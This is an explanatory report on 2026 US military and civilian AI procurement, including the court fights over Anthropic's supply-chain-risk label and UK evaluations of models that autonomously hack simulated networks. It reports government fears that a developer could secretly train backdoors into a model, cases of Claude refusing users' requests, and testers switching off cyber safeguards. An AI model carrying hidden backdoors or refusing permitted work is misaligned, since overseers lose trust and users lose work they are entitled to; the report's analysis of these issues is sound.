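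The first version was also vague about surveillance. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which left open whether constrained monitoring was acceptable and whether records sold by data brokers counted as private. After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added new terms on March 2. These bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with commercially purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions.

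The additions addressed much of Amodei's concern about purchased data. But they apply only to intentional surveillance, so they do not cover his worry that a model might collect more than its user intended.

OpenAI relies mainly on technical protections. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government. The company argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the device. That is probably true of most such weapons, although a drone with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a cloud model.

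The Pentagon's position is hard to understand. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, which Anthropic had no technical means of doing. OpenAI, which ran its own filters on the service, seems to have had more power to interfere, and the Pentagon accepted that. The Decoder noted that everyone was asking why the Pentagon had accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it refused from Anthropic. The phrase "all lawful purposes" may be the main reason, since it let Hegseth say he had conceded nothing. The hostility between the administration and Anthropic probably mattered too. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

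Google signed a deal with the Pentagon on April 27. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed amending its Pentagon contract. More than 580 employees had signed a letter urging its chief executive to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web. The Information reported the contract's wording, but Reuters could not verify the report. According to that account, carried by The Jerusalem Post, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The last phrase could apply to both items, in which case supervised mass surveillance would be acceptable. Under the reported terms, Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings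 and filters when the government asks.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). He seems to be right about the reported wording, because "should not" is weaker than "shall not" and the supplier has agreed in advance to change the filters that might have helped enforce it.

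| Supplier | Permitted use | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (rejected) | Most uses | Mass surveillance prohibited | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Anthropic cannot change a deployed model |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Intentional surveillance prohibited | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
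| Google (as reported) | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | Same | Google, but it must adjust them on request |
| xAI | "All lawful use" | Not public | Not public | Not public |

xAI had agreed to its terms by February 23, before the ultimatum expired, which gave the Pentagon at least one possible replacement for Claude.

In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, uses the phrase "lawful operational use" and does not mention any supplier limits. Officials also said they wanted to avoid depending on one supplier, which was sensible after the trouble with Claude. Having many suppliers reduces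 each company's bargaining power, because the Pentagon can respond to a refusal by switching to another. A supplier's own limits are therefore likely to last only if most of its rivals insist on similar ones.

### The clause for civilian agencies

GSA proposed a similar term for civilian purchases on March 6, a week after the ban. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require suppliers to license the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". But suppliers would not have to retrain a model or change its weights.

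In effect, GSA would have required a supplier to lift two of its three layers of safeguards, the usage policy and any filters based on it. Refusals that came from the model's training could have stayed, so the requirement would not have helped the CDC staff whose requests Claude refused in 2025 if those refusals came from training. It would have removed the restrictions that a supplier can most easily adjust for one customer.

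GSA published a revision in June after strong objections from industry. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revision replaced the broad license with one limited to the purposes and scope of each contract. An agency that bought a model to summarize public comments could no longer claim a right to use it for every lawful purpose. The revision also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with an instruction to use American models as much as possible.

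GSA released the final version in late September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that it would take effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a change to purchasing rules that GSA can make before formal rulemaking. A formal rule will follow, with another round of public comment. The clause covers language models that the government buys, but not those a contractor uses only internally. GSA can suspend a model at any time. A supplier must report any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails within seven days, so GSA evidently sees some value in suppliers' safeguards.

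Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A usage policy can therefore bind a civilian agency only where it does not contradict the clause. GSA planned to add the clause to its main contract schedule on November 6.

By then GSA was promoting Claude again. In late October it expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies 40% off usage charges with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

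### Should Congress set the limits?

Each side's best argument also supports legislation. If elected officials should decide what the military may do with AI, Congress is well placed to decide, and if surveillance law is out of date, only Congress can amend it. A new prohibition would also apply under contracts that suppliers have already signed, because the prohibited use would no longer be a "lawful use", whichever company made the model. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive the prohibition, because it has no authority to waive requirements set by statute.

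In late April 2026, however, Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI. Advocates hoped to add limits to the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy. Committees in both chambers expected to work on the bill that summer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wanted more openness about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before the military uses a system. He said lawmakers had been contacting his group more often in recent weeks.

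Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a "five-second rule" to give a human time to think before an AI weapon acts. Without a few seconds, the group argued, the operator can end up approving whatever the system proposes. The rule is appealing because inspectors could measure compliance with it much more easily than with a phrase like "appropriate human oversight". But five seconds may be too long when a missile is approaching, and it is far too short to check why a model chose a particular building as a target. A workable law would probably need different rules for missile defense and for choosing whom to attack. The group also wanted Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, which would be hard to combine with Hegseth's goal of deploying new models within 30 days.

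A surveillance law might be easier to write because Congress could require a warrant for government purchases of Americans' data without defining AI. Amodei noted that these purchases had already drawn opposition from both parties. Such a law would protect people whichever model the government used, including one it built itself. Enforcement would still be difficult, since much of the work is classified and the people under surveillance would rarely find out. But inspectors general and congressional committees, unlike a supplier, can demand classified records.

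## March to December 2026: courts decide whether a supplier's limits are a security risk

Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions in 2026 about the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticizing it. In September, two of three judges on a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Claude from its supply chain. Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but the parties disagreed over whether it may also declare a supplier a security risk after a quarrel over contract terms.

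### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, so there were two cases. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the law blog Notice & Comment described as rarely used.

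A supplier can challenge a section 3252 designation in district court. Under the 2018 act, only the D.C. Circuit can hear disputes over section 4713, and the supplier has 60 days after notification to file there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed a case under each section on March 9.

The statutes are similar, but several differences in wording mattered. Lin's August order quotes the older definition, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the newer one.

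| | Section 3252 (California case) | Section 4713 (D.C. Circuit case) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
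| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology, in national security systems or elsewhere |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| How far an exclusion reaches | Contracts and subcontracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier to do work for the agency |

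Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 3252 also requires a notice to congressional committees that discusses the less intrusive measures and why they would not work.

The Pentagon had an easier task under section 4713 because it did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Whether it had to show malice is less clear. In both definitions, "maliciously" applies only to introducing an unwanted function. Sabotage also implies bad intent, but a person can manipulate a product without meaning harm. Whether the Pentagon had to show malice therefore depended largely on how broadly a court read "otherwise manipulate".

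Neither statute supports the boycott of Anthropic that Hegseth announced on X. The government's lawyers conceded this and did not defend it.

### The California case

Lin first ruled on March 26, when she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. In the ruling, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Government counsel had suggested at the hearing that Anthropic showed subversive tendencies by "questioning" how the military used its technology and by criticizing the government in the press. Lin replied that the statute did not support the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government.

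The injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before Trump's and Hegseth's posts. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still switch suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On August 27, Lin decided the case without a trial because the two sides largely agreed on the facts. By then the government had compiled the official record of its own decision, and the record contained little.

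The only analysis supporting the designation was Emil Michael's four-page memorandum, which he finished one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", but nothing in the record explained how Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the government did not rebut the company's evidence that it could not do so.

Michael's account changed within a week. In a March 17 declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, on March 24, left this out and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by secretly training harmful behavior into it.

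This concern is plausible, but it applies to every AI developer, because nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned, and testers could miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and other developers.

Lin found other gaps. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. He said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the required discussion of milder measures. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for signs of tampering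 and did not claim to have found any.

To win its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government would then have to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Lin held that Anthropic's public arguments about military AI were protected, even though they arose from a contract negotiation. She found direct evidence of motive in the memorandum's complaint about the company's hostility in the press. The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly. Lin did not accept this, because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same limits for two years without recording any supply chain concerns. Its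 lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract allowed, which implied that accepting Hegseth's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin concluded that a ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies went far beyond a customer's decision to stop buying. She added that the government would also have lost under the more lenient test for employers and customers. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not give a clear yes or no.

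**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legal right. Anthropic had a right to compete for a contract, though not to receive one, and it lost that right along with some of its reputation. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Lin found no emergency that justified acting before giving notice. She also thought notice would have been useful, because the main fear in the memorandum rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could have corrected.

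**Administrative law.** Lin held that the designation violated section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts or hacks by an adversary, but Anthropic had openly stated its position on a contract. The government's shifting reasons and rushed paperwork suggested to her that officials had written the justification to fit a decision Hegseth had already made. She also ruled that nine departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, Treasury, State and GSA, had cut Anthropic off without legal authority.

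Anthropic lost on some claims. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's directive exceeded his powers and violated the separation of powers, because the company had cited a few procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president lacked constitutional authority. Five agencies, including the VA and NASA, won on the claim that they had acted without legal authority, because the record did not show that their actions were final, but they lost on the speech and due process claims. Four other agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim because there was no evidence that they had taken part.

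Lin granted a permanent injunction and set aside both Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. Her ruling still allowed agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. It could not affect the exclusion under section 4713, which only the D.C. Circuit could review.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case went on. It pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring the company to supply Claude for up to six more months while banning other contractors from using it. That requirement weakens a claim of urgent danger, although a department can reasonably stop buying a product it still depends on before it has finished replacing it.

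Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to grant a stay on April 8. They reasoned that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", while a stay would have put judges in charge of how the Pentagon obtained important technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

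The order did not settle whether the exclusion was lawful, because a decision on a stay is about who should bear the risk of a mistake until the case is decided. The panel agreed to hear the case quickly, but from April 8 its order left one designation in force while Lin's injunction blocked the other.

At the hearing on May 19, Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson strongly criticized Hegseth's decision.

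Anthropic had meanwhile asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and received an answer by June 4, three months after the exclusion began. The court soon combined a second petition with the first, and the panel then denied both.

### The majority's reasons

Katsas wrote the opinion of September 25, and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by section 4713, and they gave three facts in support:

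- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent the model from performing certain tasks.
- These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

The opinion describes at some length how Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A military buyer might well find that unsettling. A model trained to respect privacy might not readily carry out a lawful surveillance task even if the contract allowed it, and no set of tests can cover every order a commander might give.

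This reasoning is too broad. If built-in restrictions make a model a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any of its AI suppliers. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI also runs safety filters on the service it provides to the Pentagon. The two limits in dispute were contractual, and Claude's training would have stayed the same if Anthropic had given them up. The "any lawful use" term would therefore not have removed the first two problems on the court's list.

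The courts also read the third fact differently. Lin saw no evidence of a future saboteur in an executive asking about the operation without trying to stop it. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it enough that the episode left the Pentagon uncertain. The disagreement comes partly from the statutes, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary", and partly from different views of how far judges should defer to a secretary of war on security. The majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that weighing the risks of new technology was his job.

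On speech, the majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's long essay in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only once he had finally refused the "all lawful uses" term. In Katsas's view, "The nub of this dispute was contractual". He acknowledged the "pungent statements" in Hegseth's post but thought the post was mainly about access to Claude.

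The timing alone doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the majority's view, since he tied the threat to the contract term, but Michael's memorandum supports Anthropic's, since he counted the company's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust. Hegseth would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had refused privately. It is much less clear that he would have used a security designation to do it, and a contract dispute is an even weaker explanation for the ban on agencies with no military role. That ban was at issue in Lin's case but not in the D.C. Circuit's, which may partly explain why the rulings differed.

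The majority rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons and then given it a fair chance to respond. "Promptly" overstates the Pentagon's speed, because Anthropic received the notice on March 4 but, according to its brief, did not get the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued.

The ruling is also in tension with the same court's August 18 decision on Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a "Chinese military company", unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for urgency. Section 4713 has an express exception for urgent cases, and the majority accepted that Hegseth had used it lawfully. But Lin had seen no urgency in the parallel designation, and on March 4 Michael was still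 telling Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion, because Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That was enough to decide the case in the company's favor, so she did not reach the First Amendment claim. Her position is narrower than Lin's because it does not depend on Hegseth's motives. It would also protect a supplier that had never spoken publicly.

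The statute's wording gives her conclusion considerable support. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, which all suggest interference with a product without the buyer's knowledge. A manufacturer that designs its own product in a way the buyer knows about does not fit easily in that list. The definition also refers to manipulating a product "so as to" disrupt or deny its use, which seems to describe a purpose, and Anthropic's purpose was to sell the Pentagon a working model with two conditions attached.

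The majority's reading also has textual support. The 2010 statute used the word "adversary", but eight years later Congress wrote "any person", presumably on purpose. "So as to" can describe a result as well as an aim. The supplier's intentions may also matter little to an officer whose software has just rejected a command.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat. Lin had reached a similar conclusion about the older statute. A 2010 Senate report described counterfeit parts and malicious code, and Pentagon instructions from 2012 referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

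Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still avoid a model it distrusts by letting a contract expire, choosing a competitor or writing its requirements into the next solicitation. But it would lose a quick way to keep the supplier out of other companies' subcontracts. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing powers were not enough for this. She noted that Michael had not raised the problem in his memorandum, and that the rules on debarment (formally barring a company from federal contracts) already restrict many subcontracts.

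### What is still in force

Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal acts. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's boycott, and she stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's separate exclusion under section 4713. Neither court can overrule the other, so their conflicting views on the First Amendment will remain until a higher court, or the full D.C. Circuit, takes up the question.

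As a result, civilian agencies can buy Claude, but the Pentagon still excludes Anthropic. Consistent with this, GSA expanded its agreement with the company in October.

The Pentagon has given contractors little public guidance on what this means for them. Asked about the case in October, it told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Its fullest instructions are still those from March, when its chief information officer applied the prohibition to all contracts with defense companies and told officials to add it to current and future ones. The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed in early September.

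Justice Department lawyers told Lin in court that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley Rein. They said a contractor could use Claude for its commercial business, for other agencies, and even, under a general license, to write software for a military system.

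Those assurances concerned the designation that Lin has since set aside. They may be a fair guide to section 4713, which also concerns subcontracts that use a supplier to perform work for the agency, but a contractor would be unwise to rely on them alone. After the April order, MeriTalk reported that the label still in effect blocked contractors from any use of Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

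| What a defense contractor wants to do | Position since September 25 |
|---|---|
| Hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work | Barred |
| Supply the Pentagon with a product that has Claude inside it | Barred; the majority treated this as part of the risk |
| Use Claude as a tool to write code for a Pentagon system | Unclear; allowed under the old designation, but the contract may forbid it |
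| Use Claude for a civilian agency | Not covered by the Pentagon's exclusion |
| Use Claude for commercial work | Not covered |

A careful contractor would need to know where its staff use Claude, keep Claude out of anything delivered to the Pentagon, and ask the contracting officer in writing about the third row. The hardest cases are probably products containing code Claude wrote before March. Removing a model from a network is fairly straightforward, but nobody can easily separate out every line of code it helped write.

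### The argument over open-ended power

TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic. In the California case, associations representing government contractors described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They said some companies would have to redesign what they sold to the government, and feared that officials could treat other suppliers as they had treated Anthropic, without any "findings or process".

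Trade groups remained concerned after the September ruling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the four groups in the D.C. case, argued that it widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). These groups represent companies that sell to the government, so they want limits on its power to exclude those companies. Their concern is still reasonable, because a supplier can check its code for backdoors but has little control over whether an official loses trust in it. If refusing one contract term can lead to a security designation, suppliers will hesitate to refuse any term that the Pentagon calls essential.

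The requirement to consider less intrusive measures should limit this power. Lin found that Hegseth had repeated the statutory phrase without showing that anyone had considered alternatives. The requirement would give suppliers little protection if officials could meet it by repeating the statute's wording.

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. The only brief supporting the government was by Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

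Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

That is a good argument for demanding clear terms and for refusing to buy from a company that won't accept them, but a weaker one for the designation. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the Pentagon could have avoided much of the uncertainty by accepting that offer. Thayer's point is stronger for a supplier that is vague about its limits or reinterprets them during an operation, which is how Michael described the December 4 meeting.

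### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

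In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court had a good chance of agreeing to rehear the case, though full courts rarely do. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The petition was still undecided when he wrote on November 20.

If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment. That would not by itself let Claude back into the Pentagon, because the exclusion took effect in March and the court refused to suspend it. Anthropic would need a new stay or a final win. Even then, ordinary purchasing law would allow the Pentagon to decline to buy Claude.

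## Spring 2026: models that find software flaws, and copying by foreign rivals

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The company had concluded that the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Earlier arguments for guarding frontier models had relied heavily on forecasts, but officials now had a working example. The Pentagon had recently labeled Anthropic a security risk and excluded Claude, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that exclusion the day after the announcement.

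### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to its skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, a developer that builds a much better programming assistant will probably find that it is also better at hacking.

Over a few weeks, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws unknown to a program's developers. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human guidance.

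Maintainers fixed the flaws that Anthropic described publicly, so the evidence for those is good. The total number of flaws was harder to check in April because, for many unpatched ones, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

Anthropic limited access through a program called Project Glasswing. It provided the model for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It planned to develop filters for the most dangerous outputs, try them on a less risky model and eventually release models of this class widely.

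This gives defenders a head start. If a browser maker fixes a flaw in April, a criminal who gets a similar model in October can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the update. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 organizations. In October, Anthropic opened a three-level access program that lets approved security professionals use its most capable models with fewer filters.

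Glasswing was also a limit set by the supplier, and a much stronger one than the two the Pentagon had rejected, because Anthropic could enforce it by denying most people access to Mythos. In April the company itself decided who got access, though in June the government would force it to withdraw two newer models. Calling a product too powerful for ordinary customers also brings a company a lot of publicity, so it helps that testers with no commercial stake examined the model too.

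### What the UK institute measured

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models partly on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help.

The AI Security Institute published its first results on Mythos Preview in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, each of which tests a specific skill. No model could complete an exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower,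 a simulation focused on industrial control technology.

These targets were easy because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

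In later tests by the AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic's restraint could therefore delay access to these capabilities only until its competitors offered them.

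The institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the length nearly sixfold in a year. Newer models then beat the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

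On December 1, the institute published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The two ranges differ in more than difficulty:

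| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the network | Weak | Hardened, with many standard defenses |
| Route in | Planted by the testers | None planted |
| Starting point | Inside the network | No login credentials, but more internal access than intended because of a setup error |
| People defending it | None | None |
| Results | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 later | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

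GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Luck is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs, since a model with a true success rate of three in four on this range would achieve that only about 3% of the time.

### What a test without defenders can show

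Zero Energy shows that a model can find its own way through a network that competent people tried to secure. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The range had automated security controls, but no staff watched for intruders or responded to them. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would stay hidden, keep its access or do serious damage on a live network. An intruder that spends 15 hours on a network gives a security team many chances to notice it. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. Because of the setup error, the results are better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how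 well they break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately.

The attacks faced no defenders, but they cost so little that they could be dangerous even if most of them failed. If real security teams stopped 95% of such attacks, an attacker could still get into 50 networks by trying 1,000 at $168 each, for a total of $168,000. Both the 95% and the assumption that real networks would cost no more to attack are guesses.

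The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results are therefore closer to what someone could do after stealing the weights and removing the refusals than to what a member of the public could do with either model. OpenAI said it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader cyber help.

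OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of its own safety framework. One way for a model to qualify is to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, and Zero Energy supports the rating on that point. Another, as OpenAI defines it, is to develop working exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The evidence for this second ability is more mixed. In tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

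### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks apparently did not rise for several months, as they should have if criminals were already using these abilities widely. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. He noted that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

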